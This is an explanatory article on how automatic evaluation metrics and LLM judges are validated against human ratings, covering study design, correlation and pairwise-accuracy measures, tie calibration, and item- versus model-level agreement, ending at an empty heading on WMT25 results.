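# Validating automatic evaluation scores against human judgements

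## What it means to validate an automatic score

An automatic evaluation score is a number that a computer program gives to the output of an AI system, such as a translation or a summary, so that nobody has to read and grade it. Validating the score means testing whether it agrees with human judgement. Machine translation researchers have run such tests since the early 2000s, and researchers in many other fields have since done the same.

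The main reason for using automatic scores is cost. In 2026 the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had human annotators judge 48 systems. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on building substitute reference translations, counts 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors in the released data. At one minute an item, an assumed and probably optimistic pace, the annotation would take about 1,700 hours, or a working year for one person. A developer who changes a system every few days cannot pay for that much annotation each time.

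BLEU, one of the oldest and most popular automatic scores, measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. This overlap matters only as a stand-in for something else. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compares the score to what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint. In a trial of an AIDS drug, for example, researchers may measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of whether patients live longer or better, which makes sense only if the amount of virus predicts those outcomes. Evaluating text usually involves two such substitutions, because the score stands in for raters' opinions, and those opinions stand in for how useful the system is to the people who will use it.

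A *metric* is any procedure that scores outputs automatically, such as a formula like BLEU, a set of tests that a piece of code must pass, or an *LLM judge*, which is a large language model prompted or trained to give scores. *Human ratings* are people's scores or preferences, and they are the standard for judging the metric. An *item* is one input together with a model's output for it, such as a German sentence and one English translation. A *model* (or *system*) is what researchers compare, and its score is the average over its items. In a *validation study*, researchers collect metric scores and human ratings for the same outputs and measure how well they agree.

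### The steps of a validation study

Researchers validating a metric first choose the systems whose outputs it will score. Reiter, in *How to Validate Metrics*, recommends using outputs from real systems rather than texts by human writers, and choosing systems that use different technologies. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, recommends a range from simple baselines to the best available systems, including a few variants of a single system, such as copies trained on less data. Both set the minimum at five systems. Variety matters because a metric can be biased against one kind of system. BLEU scores correlate poorly with human judgements of rule-based translation systems, and Wei notes that BLEU's correlations with human judgement rose once studies left those systems out.

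The next step is to draw a sample of items, preferably at random from the material on which the metric will later be used. People should then rate the sampled outputs blind, without knowing the metric's scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations colour users' opinions of language models, three raters scored 54 submissions per task with the same instructions as the LLM judge and without seeing its scores. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that detect anomalies, did not use blind rating. Five experts saw the correct answer, the model's answer, and the judge's score and explanation for 370 questions, then said whether they agreed with the judge, which they did 93.8% of the time. The team acknowledged that blind scoring would best limit anchoring (the pull of a number one has already seen), but thought five separate scores per answer too laborious.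 The 93.8% is hard to compare with figures from blind rating, because an expert who would have given a 3 may well accept the judge's 4.

The metric has to score the same outputs that people rated. In the error-marking task for metrics at WMT26 (2026), entrants must return results for every translation by every system in each language pair they enter. To turn the errors into a score, the organisers subtract 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors gets 85. Before the deadline, the leaderboard compares each metric with the annotations of a simple baseline program, so entrants cannot use it to tune their metric to the human ratings that will decide the result.

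Researchers then measure the agreement, usually with a correlation coefficient, which is high when the two sets of scores rise and fall together, or with the share of items on which the scores match. They can compare scores for single items or averages for whole models, and a metric can do well on one and badly on the other. The result means little unless we also know how well people agree with each other. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark of question answering over intelligence reports, had three annotators. Its LLM judge, GPT-5.4, gave the same score as two of them in 80% and 75% of cases, and the same as the third, who was stricter, in 63%. On overall quality, the judge's highest correlation with an annotator was 0.43, while the highest between two annotators was 0.42. By that standard the judge is about as good as another annotator, but the standard is modest because the annotators'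 own scores for overall quality were only loosely related.

Any such figure comes from a sample and would vary with a different one, so researchers should report a confidence interval or a significance test with it. A 2021 analysis by Deutsch and colleagues, cited in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), found wide confidence intervals for summarisation metrics. When WMT tested in 2017 which metrics for Chinese-to-English translation were significantly better than others, nine shared first place.

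Last, the researchers state what the result covers. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants go beyond what the user asked for, claims only that its judge is good enough for comparing overall pass rates, not that it is interchangeable with humans. It also notes that its raters were crowd workers, not experts, and that it had only about four items for each combination of model and situation, too few to measure agreement model by model. This second limit matters because a comparison of pass rates is safe only if the judge errs about equally for every model, which the researchers cannot check with so few items. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge scored GPT-family outputs 0.33 points above the human average and Claude-family outputs 0.16 points above it, which widened the GPT family's lead from 0.12 points under the human raters to 0.29 under the judge.

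### From agreement to trust

High agreement is a fact about one set of outputs and one group of raters. It takes an argument to get from there to trust in the metric, and the argument has four premises:

1. The human ratings measure what matters.
2. The agreement observed in the study is close to the true agreement.
3. The models in the study resemble those that the metric will score later.
4. Nobody has since optimised a model against the metric.

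If all four hold, the metric may replace people for a stated use.

Researchers tend to assume that the human ratings are sound. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe the usual test as one of convergent validity, meaning that a new measure correlates with an established measure of the same thing. This proves little if the established measure is poor, and they argue that in text generation it often is, because researchers define their criteria vaguely or not at all. Sometimes the human and automatic scores don't even measure the same thing. The annotators of SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, looked at five summaries together and scored them from 1 to 5. Later researchers compared these ratings with scores from LLM judges that saw each summary alone and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, in one case without any definition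 of fluency. Even careful ratings can fail to reflect how useful a text is. Of the 34 papers in Reiter's review, only one compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task using the output, and every correlation it found was low or negative.

Both chance and selection can make the agreement in a small study look better than it is. *GeopoliticalQA* chose GPT-5.4 as its judge because that model agreed best with the annotators, then reported the same agreement as validation. The best of several candidates on one sample will, on average, do somewhat worse on the next. The effect may be small in this case, but only a fresh set of ratings, not used to choose the judge, could show whether it is.

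It is harder to know whether a result carries over to other models. Reiter warns that a study of one type of neural network validates the metric for that type only. His review of BLEU covers 284 correlations, including those from ten successive WMT contests in translating news from English into German. Although these contests were similar, the correlation was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. Some of this difference may be chance, but Reiter suspects that the details of the systems, the texts and the rating procedure matter a lot. The general quality of the outputs matters too. Oliva and colleagues cite work by Novikova and others in which word-overlap metrics could identify bad outputs but were poor at distinguishing medium ones from good ones. A metric validated when many systems were bad may therefore fail when most are good.

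Optimising for a metric breaks the link between score and quality more directly. A translation system can generate many candidate translations and keep the one that the metric favours, which raises its score whether or not readers prefer the result. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the contest's automatic ranking may be biased towards systems that do this.

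More ratings of the same kind would reduce sampling error but would not fix the other problems. Even if the original study had no flaws, its validation of a metric can stop holding if new kinds of models appear or developers start to tune their models to the score.

### Which uses need more evidence

How much of this a researcher has to establish depends on what the score is for. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using LLM judges, adopts the view that one should ask whether a tool is adequate for a particular purpose, user and setting. It gives the example of summarisation, where an error in a summary that informs medical decisions does far more harm than one in a summary of book reviews, so the evaluation needs different criteria and priorities.

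A score used for quick checks during development needs the least validation. BLEU was meant to help developers weed out bad ideas, and Reiter concludes that the evidence supports this use for machine translation, where most system-level correlations with human judgements were reasonably high. If the score leads a developer to keep a bad idea, human ratings of the finished system will usually reveal the mistake. Wrongly discarding a good idea is a real loss, but a developer with many ideas to try can often accept it.

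An automatic score needs stronger validation when it supports published results. Reiter does not think BLEU should be the main evidence for a scientific claim, and he rejects its use for single texts and for tasks other than translation. A public ranking needs even stronger validation, because it has to order closely matched systems and because the people being ranked have a reason to raise their scores. The WMT25 organisers shared their automatic ranking with participants only as a preliminary result, to be replaced by an official ranking based on human evaluation, which they called more reliable.

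Training a model against a metric is the most demanding use of it. A metric can be right about the averages of whole models but wrong about single outputs, which are what training uses. Wei therefore raises the possibility of training only for metrics that agree with people about single outputs. Even for these metrics, no earlier validation study can remove the problem that training itself changes the outputs. It pushes the model towards whatever the metric rewards, including the metric's mistakes, so the outputs become unlike those in the study and the fourth premise is false.

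### How often researchers validate their LLM judges

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) give the broadest picture of current practice in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. They collected 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and INLG) between 2020 and 2025, used several language models to extract each paper's evaluation methods, and analysed the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. They left out tasks such as coding, where outputs can be checked by running them. The share of papers using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers validated a judge against human ratings, about a third of those that used one.

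Over the whole period 679 papers used an LLM judge, and they divide as follows:

| What the paper did | Papers | Share of judge papers |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the judge with human ratings | 254 | 37.4% |
| Had both judge scores and human ratings, but reported no comparison | 179 | 26.4% |
| Had no human evaluation | 246 | 36.2% |

The 254 papers with a comparison make up less than 8% of all 3,334. The middle row is the most surprising, because 76.3% of the papers in it had used the judge and the raters on at least one common criterion. Most of these teams already had the ratings they needed and could probably have reported the agreement with little extra work.

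These counts are approximate. A language model decided whether each paper contained a comparison, and when nine researchers checked 90 papers by hand, they agreed with it in 88.9% of cases. Some authors who made no comparison may also have relied on an earlier validation of the same judge. Yang and colleagues accept this evidence in their checklist if a public set of human ratings covers the quality being scored. Otherwise, they ask authors to have people rate a subset for each criterion.

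The results of the papers that did validate support that last demand. In a subset of 70 papers that the team read by hand, LLM judges correlated moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and for coherence was around 0.4 or lower, with wide variation between studies. A good correlation on overall quality therefore doesn't justify using the same judge for fluency. Authors often don't specify which quality a metric is supposed to measure; in 50 papers with automatic metrics, two annotators found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric did so.

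## How agreement between a metric and human raters is calculated

Researchers calculate agreement in several ways, and each uses part of the information in the two sets of scores and discards the rest. The most common measures are Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation and pairwise accuracy. An invented example shows how they work. People have rated the outputs of six models on a scale from 1 to 5, and a metric has scored the same outputs from 0 to 100:

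| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Metric score | 52 | 60 | 57 | 66 | 64 | 71 |

The metric gets the order nearly right. Its only mistakes are to put B above C and D above E.

### Four measures for the same six models

Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how close the models come to a straight line when we plot metric scores against human means. Write xᵢ for the human mean of model i, yᵢ for its metric score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all models. Then

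r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The numerator is large when models that people rate above average also get above-average metric scores. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the example, the numerator is 15.33 and the denominator is 16.68, so r is 0.92. Adding 20 points to every metric score, or halving them all, leaves r unchanged. Pearson's r measures only straight-line agreement, so a metric can put every model in the right order and still have an r well below 1 if its scores bunch together at one end.

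Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks instead of scores. If no two models tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

where N is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four of the six models are one rank out of place, so Σdᵢ² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Spearman ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Model F would contribute exactly the same with a metric score of 71 or 100.

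Kendall's coefficient, τ, compares the models two at a time. Six models make 15 pairs. If C is the number of pairs that the metric and people order the same way, and D the number that they order in opposite ways, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

which here is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Kendall also ignores the size of the gaps. It differs from Spearman in counting reversed pairs, whereas Spearman squares the rank differences and so reacts more strongly to one model that is far out of place.

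Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the right order, C/(C + D), which here is 13/15, or 0.87. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that it is Kendall's coefficient on another scale, with τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1. The 0.87 therefore represents the same agreement as a τ of 0.73, although it looks better. A metric that orders pairs at random scores about 0 on Kendall's coefficient and about 0.5 on pairwise accuracy.

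A paper that reports "the correlation" for this metric could therefore mean 0.92, 0.89 or 0.73. The choice can also decide which of two metrics looks better. Suppose that a second metric gives the six models 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 and 90:

| Measure | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Spearman | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Kendall | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.87 | 1.00 |

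The second metric is better for picking the winner of any pair but useless for judging how much better the winner is. E and F differ by 0.2 in the human ratings and 36 points on the metric, while A and E differ by 1.1 in the ratings and 4 points on the metric.

In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) used 12 correlation measures to rank 32 metrics by their agreement with the human ratings in SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. No two measures produced the same ranking.

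### Ties and tie calibration

Two models almost never have exactly the same average score, but two single outputs often do. If annotators mark errors, for instance, every translation without an error gets the same score. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that in the human ratings from the 2022 WMT contest, 53% of pairs of English-to-German translations of the same source text were tied, mostly because both translations were free of errors. Metric-X, a neural network trained to predict human scores, tied 0.7% of these pairs, while a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score tied 69.6%.

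Kendall's coefficient needs a rule for tied pairs, and WMT used four different rules between 2010 and 2022. None of them gave a metric credit for assigning the same score to two equally good translations. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, including all six ties. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets all six ties wrong. Under three of WMT's rules, the first metric's coefficient is 0.78 and the second's is a perfect 1.0. Under the fourth, they are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77 respectively.

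Some of the rules also let metrics benefit unfairly from ties. If a metric gives all translations of one sentence the same score, the correlation for that sentence is undefined, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. A metric could improve its result by assigning equal scores wherever the comparison was hard. Deutsch and colleagues greatly raised Metric-X's correlation just by rounding its scores into a few equal-width steps. Another WMT rule unfairly penalized ties by counting each one in a metric's scores as an error. Under that rule, MaTESe, which ties 72% of pairs, got −0.46, and breaking its ties at random would have raised this to about 0.15.

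Their remedy is a pairwise accuracy that counts ties. It adds the number of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do to the number that both score as equal, then divides the sum by the total number of pairs. In the six-output example, the first metric gets 0.93 and the second gets 0.60.

This puts metrics whose scores have many decimal places at a new disadvantage, because they hardly ever produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add *tie calibration*, which treats two outputs as tied if their metric scores differ by less than a threshold. A program tries different thresholds and keeps the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy. Suppose people score three translations 0, 0 and −5, and the metric gives them 0.91, 0.88 and 0.60. Without calibration, the metric gets two of the three pairs right. With a threshold of 0.05, the first two translations count as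 tied, and the metric gets all three pairs right.

The threshold is chosen using the same ratings that are used to judge the metric, which makes every metric look somewhat better than it is. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as necessary for a fair comparison, but a threshold does not always work on new data. When they swapped one metric's thresholds between the 2021 and 2022 contests, accuracy for English to German changed by only about 2%. For Chinese to English, the thresholds did not transfer, probably because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%.

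The resulting scores should also be compared with a baseline. In the 2022 English-to-German data, calling every pair a tie scored 0.534, and the best metric scored 0.605. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), citing work by Perrella and others, calls tie calibration unreliable.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Plain pairwise accuracy has a weakness even without ties, because it counts each pair as right or wrong however close the two models are. If the human ratings barely separate two models, their order is close to random, and so is the credit a metric gets for matching it. To address this, Thompson and colleagues proposed *soft pairwise accuracy*, which compares how certain each pair's order is under the human ratings with how certain it is under the metric.

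The measure of certainty is a p-value from a one-sided test of whether the first model is better. A program takes both models' scores on the same inputs, randomly swaps or keeps the two scores for each input, and recalculates the first model's lead. It repeats this 1,000 times, and p is the share of repetitions in which the lead was at least as large as the real one. A p near 0 means that the first model is clearly better, a p near 1 that it is clearly worse, and a p of 0.5 that the scores do not show which is better.

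Pairwise accuracy can be written with these p-values. Round each one to 0 or 1, depending on which model it favours. Then 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)| equals 1 if people and the metric favour the same model and 0 if they don't, and its average over all pairs is the pairwise accuracy. Soft pairwise accuracy is the same average without the rounding:

SPA = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ ( 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)| )

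where the sum runs over all pairs of models. Four invented pairs show the effect:

| p from human ratings | p from metric | Plain score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.06 |

In the top row, people clearly prefer the first model, but the metric gives only weak evidence that it is better. Plain pairwise accuracy counts the pair as fully right, while the soft version gives it only 0.63. In the third row, neither the human ratings nor the metric clearly separates the models, so the soft score is high even though the nominal winners differ. A metric that couldn't distinguish any pair, with p always at 0.5, would still get at least 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor score. Calculating the soft score also requires scores for individual outputs, so the twelve averages in the six-model example aren't enough.

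Thompson and colleagues compared plain and soft pairwise accuracy on data from the 2022 and 2023 WMT contests. Plain pairwise accuracy was very coarse. For English to German in 2022, the 14 models made only 91 pairs, and all the metrics did better than chance, with accuracies between 0.63 and 0.81. As a result, the 21 metrics had just 11 distinct values, and five metrics had the same one. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric its own value. Over six data sets, it also yielded 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics, and its ranking of the metrics changed less when the team left out some of the models.

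WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024 as its official measure of agreement for whole models. The contest used Spearman correlation until 2013 and switched to Pearson in 2014, because Spearman counts a swap of two nearly equal models as heavily as a swap of two very different ones. In 2021 it switched to pairwise accuracy, partly because a single unusually good or bad model could dominate Pearson. Thompson and colleagues note that pairwise accuracy, like Spearman, ignores the size of the differences between models.

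In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) chose measures of agreement to match how people use metrics, which is mostly to rank models or to rank several translations of the same text. For models they chose soft pairwise accuracy, because plain pairwise accuracy rewards or penalises metrics almost at random when a ranking is uncertain. For translations they kept pairwise accuracy with tie calibration. They dropped Pearson correlation, arguing that few people use a metric to estimate the score a human would have given. Soft pairwise accuracy is still used, for example as the main measure in *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), a study of how evaluations balance accuracy of meaning against fluency.

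Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call soft pairwise accuracy a heuristic because a p-value is neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one model is better. The p-value also depends on the number of items. With enough items, even a trivial difference produces a p-value near 0 or 1, and soft pairwise accuracy reduces to ordinary pairwise accuracy. Once the p-value reaches 0, a lead of 2 points counts the same as a lead of 20.

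### Arena-Hard's measures

Developers of chatbot benchmarks ran into the same problem. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts. An LLM judge compares each model's answers to them with those of a fixed baseline model. Its human standard is the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that introduced Arena-Hard, argues that Spearman correlation ignores the uncertainty in rankings. Two benchmarks can have nearly the same Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena even if one of them barely separates the top models.

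The team therefore defined two measures. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark don't overlap. *Agreement* is the average score over the pairs that Chatbot Arena separates with confidence. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order, −1 if in the opposite order, and 0 if the benchmark cannot separate it.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the later paper on Arena-Hard, compared three benchmarks on 20 models:

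| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The benchmarks' Spearman correlations are within four points of each other, but their agreement scores are 64 points apart. MT-Bench's agreement is low because it separated few pairs of models, not because it often ordered them differently from the voters. Twenty models make 190 pairs, of which Chatbot Arena separated about 163 and MT-Bench about 43. An agreement of 26.6% over 163 pairs also comes to about 43, so MT-Bench must have ordered practically every pair it separated as the voters did. With only 160 prompts per model, some unseparated pairs are to be expected.

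Separability does not measure whether scores are right. When LMSYS replaced the GPT-4 judge with Claude 3 Opus, Arena-Hard's separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, while its agreement fell from 89.1% to 66.7%.

The Brier score in the last row comes from weather forecasting. It treats the benchmark as a forecast of which model people will prefer, and averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0.16 or 0.36. MT-Bench has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval but lower agreement. LMSYS describes MT-Bench as underconfident and AlpacaEval as more overconfident than Arena-Hard, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more than underconfidence. The underconfident benchmark is probably the better choice for someone who has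 to choose between two models and can run more tests in doubtful cases.

Published values of these measures are hard to compare. Li and colleagues redefined agreement to average over all pairs and count as 0 any that Chatbot Arena cannot separate. No benchmark could exceed 85.8%, Chatbot Arena's separability, under that definition, so the reported 90.9% presumably uses the original one. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) gives Arena-Hard an agreement of only 75.5%. The abstract of Li and colleagues' paper gives a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings but doesn't name the coefficient.

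### For and against Pearson

WMT's decision to drop Pearson did not settle whether it should be used. The main argument for Pearson is that it uses the size of differences. In the six-model example, the metric's two mistakes concern models that people rated only 0.2 and 0.3 points apart, and Pearson counts them as small mistakes. Kendall gives every reversed pair the same weight, so each pair reversed by swapping A and F would have counted no more than either of these.

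Wei lists three reasons why WMT researchers once preferred Pearson correlation. It is more sensitive than rank correlations, its values can be compared across studies, and an established significance test exists for the difference between two Pearson correlations. The claim about comparing studies is the weakest. If we add a seventh, very bad model with a human mean of 1.0 and a metric score of 20 to the example, Pearson rises from 0.92 to 0.99, although the metric scores the other six no better than before. Kendall also rises, from 0.73 to 0.81, but the two reversed pairs still lower it.

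Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) offer evidence in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that ignoring the size of score differences can mislead. They compared tie-calibrated accuracy with a form of Pearson correlation calculated on differences. For every pair of translations of the same text, they took the difference in human score and the difference in metric score, then correlated the two across the whole test set. One of the 26 metrics in their English-to-German data uses only the translation, without the source text or a reference, so it can measure fluency but not whether the meaning is right. Tie-calibrated accuracy ranked this metric 6th, while Pearson on differences ranked it 16th.

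They traced this to the treatment of small errors. An accuracy measure that only counts pairs gives a misplaced comma the same weight in a comparison as a mistranslated sentence. In another test, they treated second and third rounds of human annotation as metrics. Pearson on differences ranked these rounds 1st and 2nd, as one would hope, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th.

The drawback of Pearson on differences is its sensitivity to outliers. When Dilanni and Deutsch changed a single human score to an extreme value, it was affected much more than tie-calibrated accuracy. They consider this tolerable because Pearson on differences withstood random noise better, and noise is always present, whereas a researcher can find and cap extreme scores.

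The broadest comparison is the one by Gao and colleagues from 2024. Their 12 measures combined Pearson, Spearman and Kendall with four ways of grouping the scores, such as averaging them for each model first or, in *global*, grouping, pooling all outputs of all models in one list. They used six collections of human ratings, covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data, and asked two main questions of each measure. The first was how well it distinguishes between metrics, expressed as the average p-value over all pairs of metrics, where lower is better. The second was how similarly it ranks the metrics on two random halves of the inputs. Some of the results:

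| Measure | Average p-value | Consistency between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, global | 0.107 | 0.774 |
| Pearson, model averages | 0.136 | 0.698 |
| Spearman, model averages | 0.339 | 0.485 |
| Kendall, model averages | 0.381 | 0.486 |

Global Pearson was the best of the 12 on both counts. The gap between Pearson and the rank correlations is widest for model averages because these collections contain between 5 and 16 models, and with 5 models Kendall's coefficient can take only 11 different values. Soft pairwise accuracy was not among the 12, but a 2026 study by Gao, Sicilia and Shi included it. On model averages from six WMT data sets, the study found more significant differences between metrics with soft pairwise accuracy than with Spearman or Kendall, but fewer than with Pearson. Thompson and colleagues had recommended soft pairwise accuracy partly because it distinguishes metrics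 better than plain pairwise accuracy, and by that standard Pearson would be better still.

But a measure can be sharp and stable and still rank metrics highly for the wrong reason. Dilanni and Deutsch's data included two metrics that never receive the translation. One scores only the source text and the other only the reference, so both give every translation of a sentence the same score. Global Pearson still ranked them 13th and 15th of 26, ahead of BLEU in 22nd place, because they predict which sentences are hard to translate, and all models tend to get lower human scores on those. Pearson on differences compares only translations of the same sentence, and it gave both metrics exactly 0. The problem therefore comes from pooling translations of different sentences rather than from Pearson's formula.

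## Judging single outputs and judging whole models

Many metrics are much better at comparing whole models than at comparing single outputs, and a few are the other way round. *Item-level agreement* is how well a metric agrees with people about single outputs, and *model-level agreement* is how well it agrees with them about the average quality of whole models. High agreement at one level is weak evidence of high agreement at the other, because different kinds of error lower each.

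### Noise averages out, but bias does not

Suppose people would score model A's translation 5 points higher than model B's on every text, and a metric's scores differ from the human scores by a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single text, these errors are large compared with the 5-point difference, so the metric scores A's translation higher only 57% of the time. Over 400 texts, the errors mostly cancel. The error in each model's average score has a standard deviation of 20/√400, or 1 point, so the metric gives A the higher average more than 99.9% of the time.

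Now suppose the metric also adds an 8-point bonus to B's score on every text, perhaps because B's style resembles the metric's training data. B then leads by 3 points on average. The metric still scores A higher on 46% of individual texts, but over 400 texts A has the higher average only about 2% of the time. Averaging over more texts reduces the noise but not the bonus, so the metric becomes more likely to wrongly rank B above A.

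"Random" here means that the errors vary from text to text, not that the metric gives a new score on each run. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, used an automatic judge that averages the scores of two language models. The judge agreed with experts about which of two translations was better in just 59.9% of pairs. Running it again would not have helped much, because when it scored 651 translations ten times each, the ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of only 3.3 points out of 100. Human scores are noisy too. Ten annotators who scored the same translations differed by a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average, so even a perfect metric would look mediocre at item level if it were compared with a single annotator.

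### Three ways to group the scores of single outputs

A bonus for one model can also hide behind excellent item-level agreement. In this invented example, the metric matches the human scores for A exactly and adds 10 points to those for B:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, human | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 70 |
| Model A, metric | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 70 |
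| Model B, human | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Model B, metric | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 |

Within each model, the metric's scores rise and fall exactly as the human ones do. On every single text, however, it prefers the worse translation, and it also puts the models in the wrong order. The Pearson correlation depends entirely on which scores we compare with which:

| Grouping | Question it answers | Correlation here |
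|---|---|---|
| By model: correlate within each model, then average | Can the metric find a model's weaker outputs? | 1.00 |
| Pooled: put all outputs in one list | Is any output with a higher score better than any with a lower one? | 0.90 |
| By input: correlate within each text, then average | Which of several translations of this text is better? | −1.00 |
| Model averages | Which model is better? | −1.00 |

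The first three rows are all item-level figures, so a paper that reports "item-level correlation" without the grouping hasn't said which of the three it means. Papers also name the groupings differently. Deutsch and colleagues call the grouping by input "group-by-item", while Gao and colleagues call it "input level" and use "item level" for the grouping by model. WMT has mostly grouped by input, but it pooled the scores in 2021 and used all three methods in 2022. When Gao and colleagues ranked metrics with different measures, the rankings differed more if the measures grouped the scores differently.

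Grouping by input exposes the bonus in this example only because there are two models. With 15 models there are 105 pairs, and only 14 include the favoured model. Even if the metric ordered all 14 pairs wrongly, its pairwise accuracy within texts would fall by at most about 13 percentage points, but the favoured model could move from last place to first.

### Sentinel metrics and pairwise differences

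One way to check a grouping is to try it on metrics that ought to fail. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced *sentinel metrics* for this purpose, which are neural networks trained on human ratings but without information that a real evaluation needs. The three described in the last section are given only the source text, only the reference or only the translation. If a sentinel does well, something other than translation quality must be producing its agreement with human ratings. Perrella and colleagues found that WMT's procedure favoured metrics trained to imitate human ratings, and they worry that even the best metrics may rely on spurious patterns in their training data.

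*Pairwise Difference Pearson* (PDP), the Pearson correlation on differences described in the last section, removes the unearned credit that pooling gives to the source-only and reference-only sentinels. Dilanni and Deutsch start by taking every pair of outputs and calculating the difference in score in both directions. These differences average zero, and both their variance and the covariance between human and metric differences are twice those of the original scores. The factors of two cancel in Pearson's formula, so correlating the differences gives the same result as correlating the scores.

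Pooled Pearson therefore amounts to comparing every output with every other, including translations of different texts. With 20 models and 500 texts, the 10,000 outputs make about 50 million pairs, and only 95,000 of them, or 0.2%, are translations of the same text. PDP keeps only those:

PDP = Σ Δh Δm / √( Σ Δh² × Σ Δm² )

Here Δh and Δm are the human and metric differences within a pair, and the sums run over all such pairs. If every model translated every text, the result is the same as subtracting each text's average from its scores and then pooling them.

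Averaging a separate correlation for each text would also avoid comparisons between texts, but it would give every text equal weight. If all the translations of a text are perfect except one with a trivial slip, that slip alone determines the text's correlation, which counts as much as the correlation for a text with serious errors. In PDP, such a small difference contributes almost nothing.

To find out which errors each measure rewards metrics for detecting, Dilanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics that each count the annotators' marks for one type of error. Their English-to-German data contain 1,884 punctuation errors, with an average penalty of 0.14 points, and 39 outputs that were not translations, with a penalty of 25 points each. Tie-calibrated accuracy ranked the punctuation metric 3rd and the non-translation metric 16th, whereas PDP ranked them 15th and 2nd. PDP's ranking is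 surely closer to what a reader cares about.

PDP does not always lower a sentinel's rank. In English-to-Spanish data, the translation-only sentinel ranked 10th under tie-calibrated accuracy but 7th under PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch trust this result less because many of the translations had perfect human scores. They also found that a bonus for a single model lowers PDP less than tie-calibrated accuracy. They consider this an advantage because model-level measures are meant to catch such a bonus, but it means PDP should not be reported alone.

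### The results of WMT25

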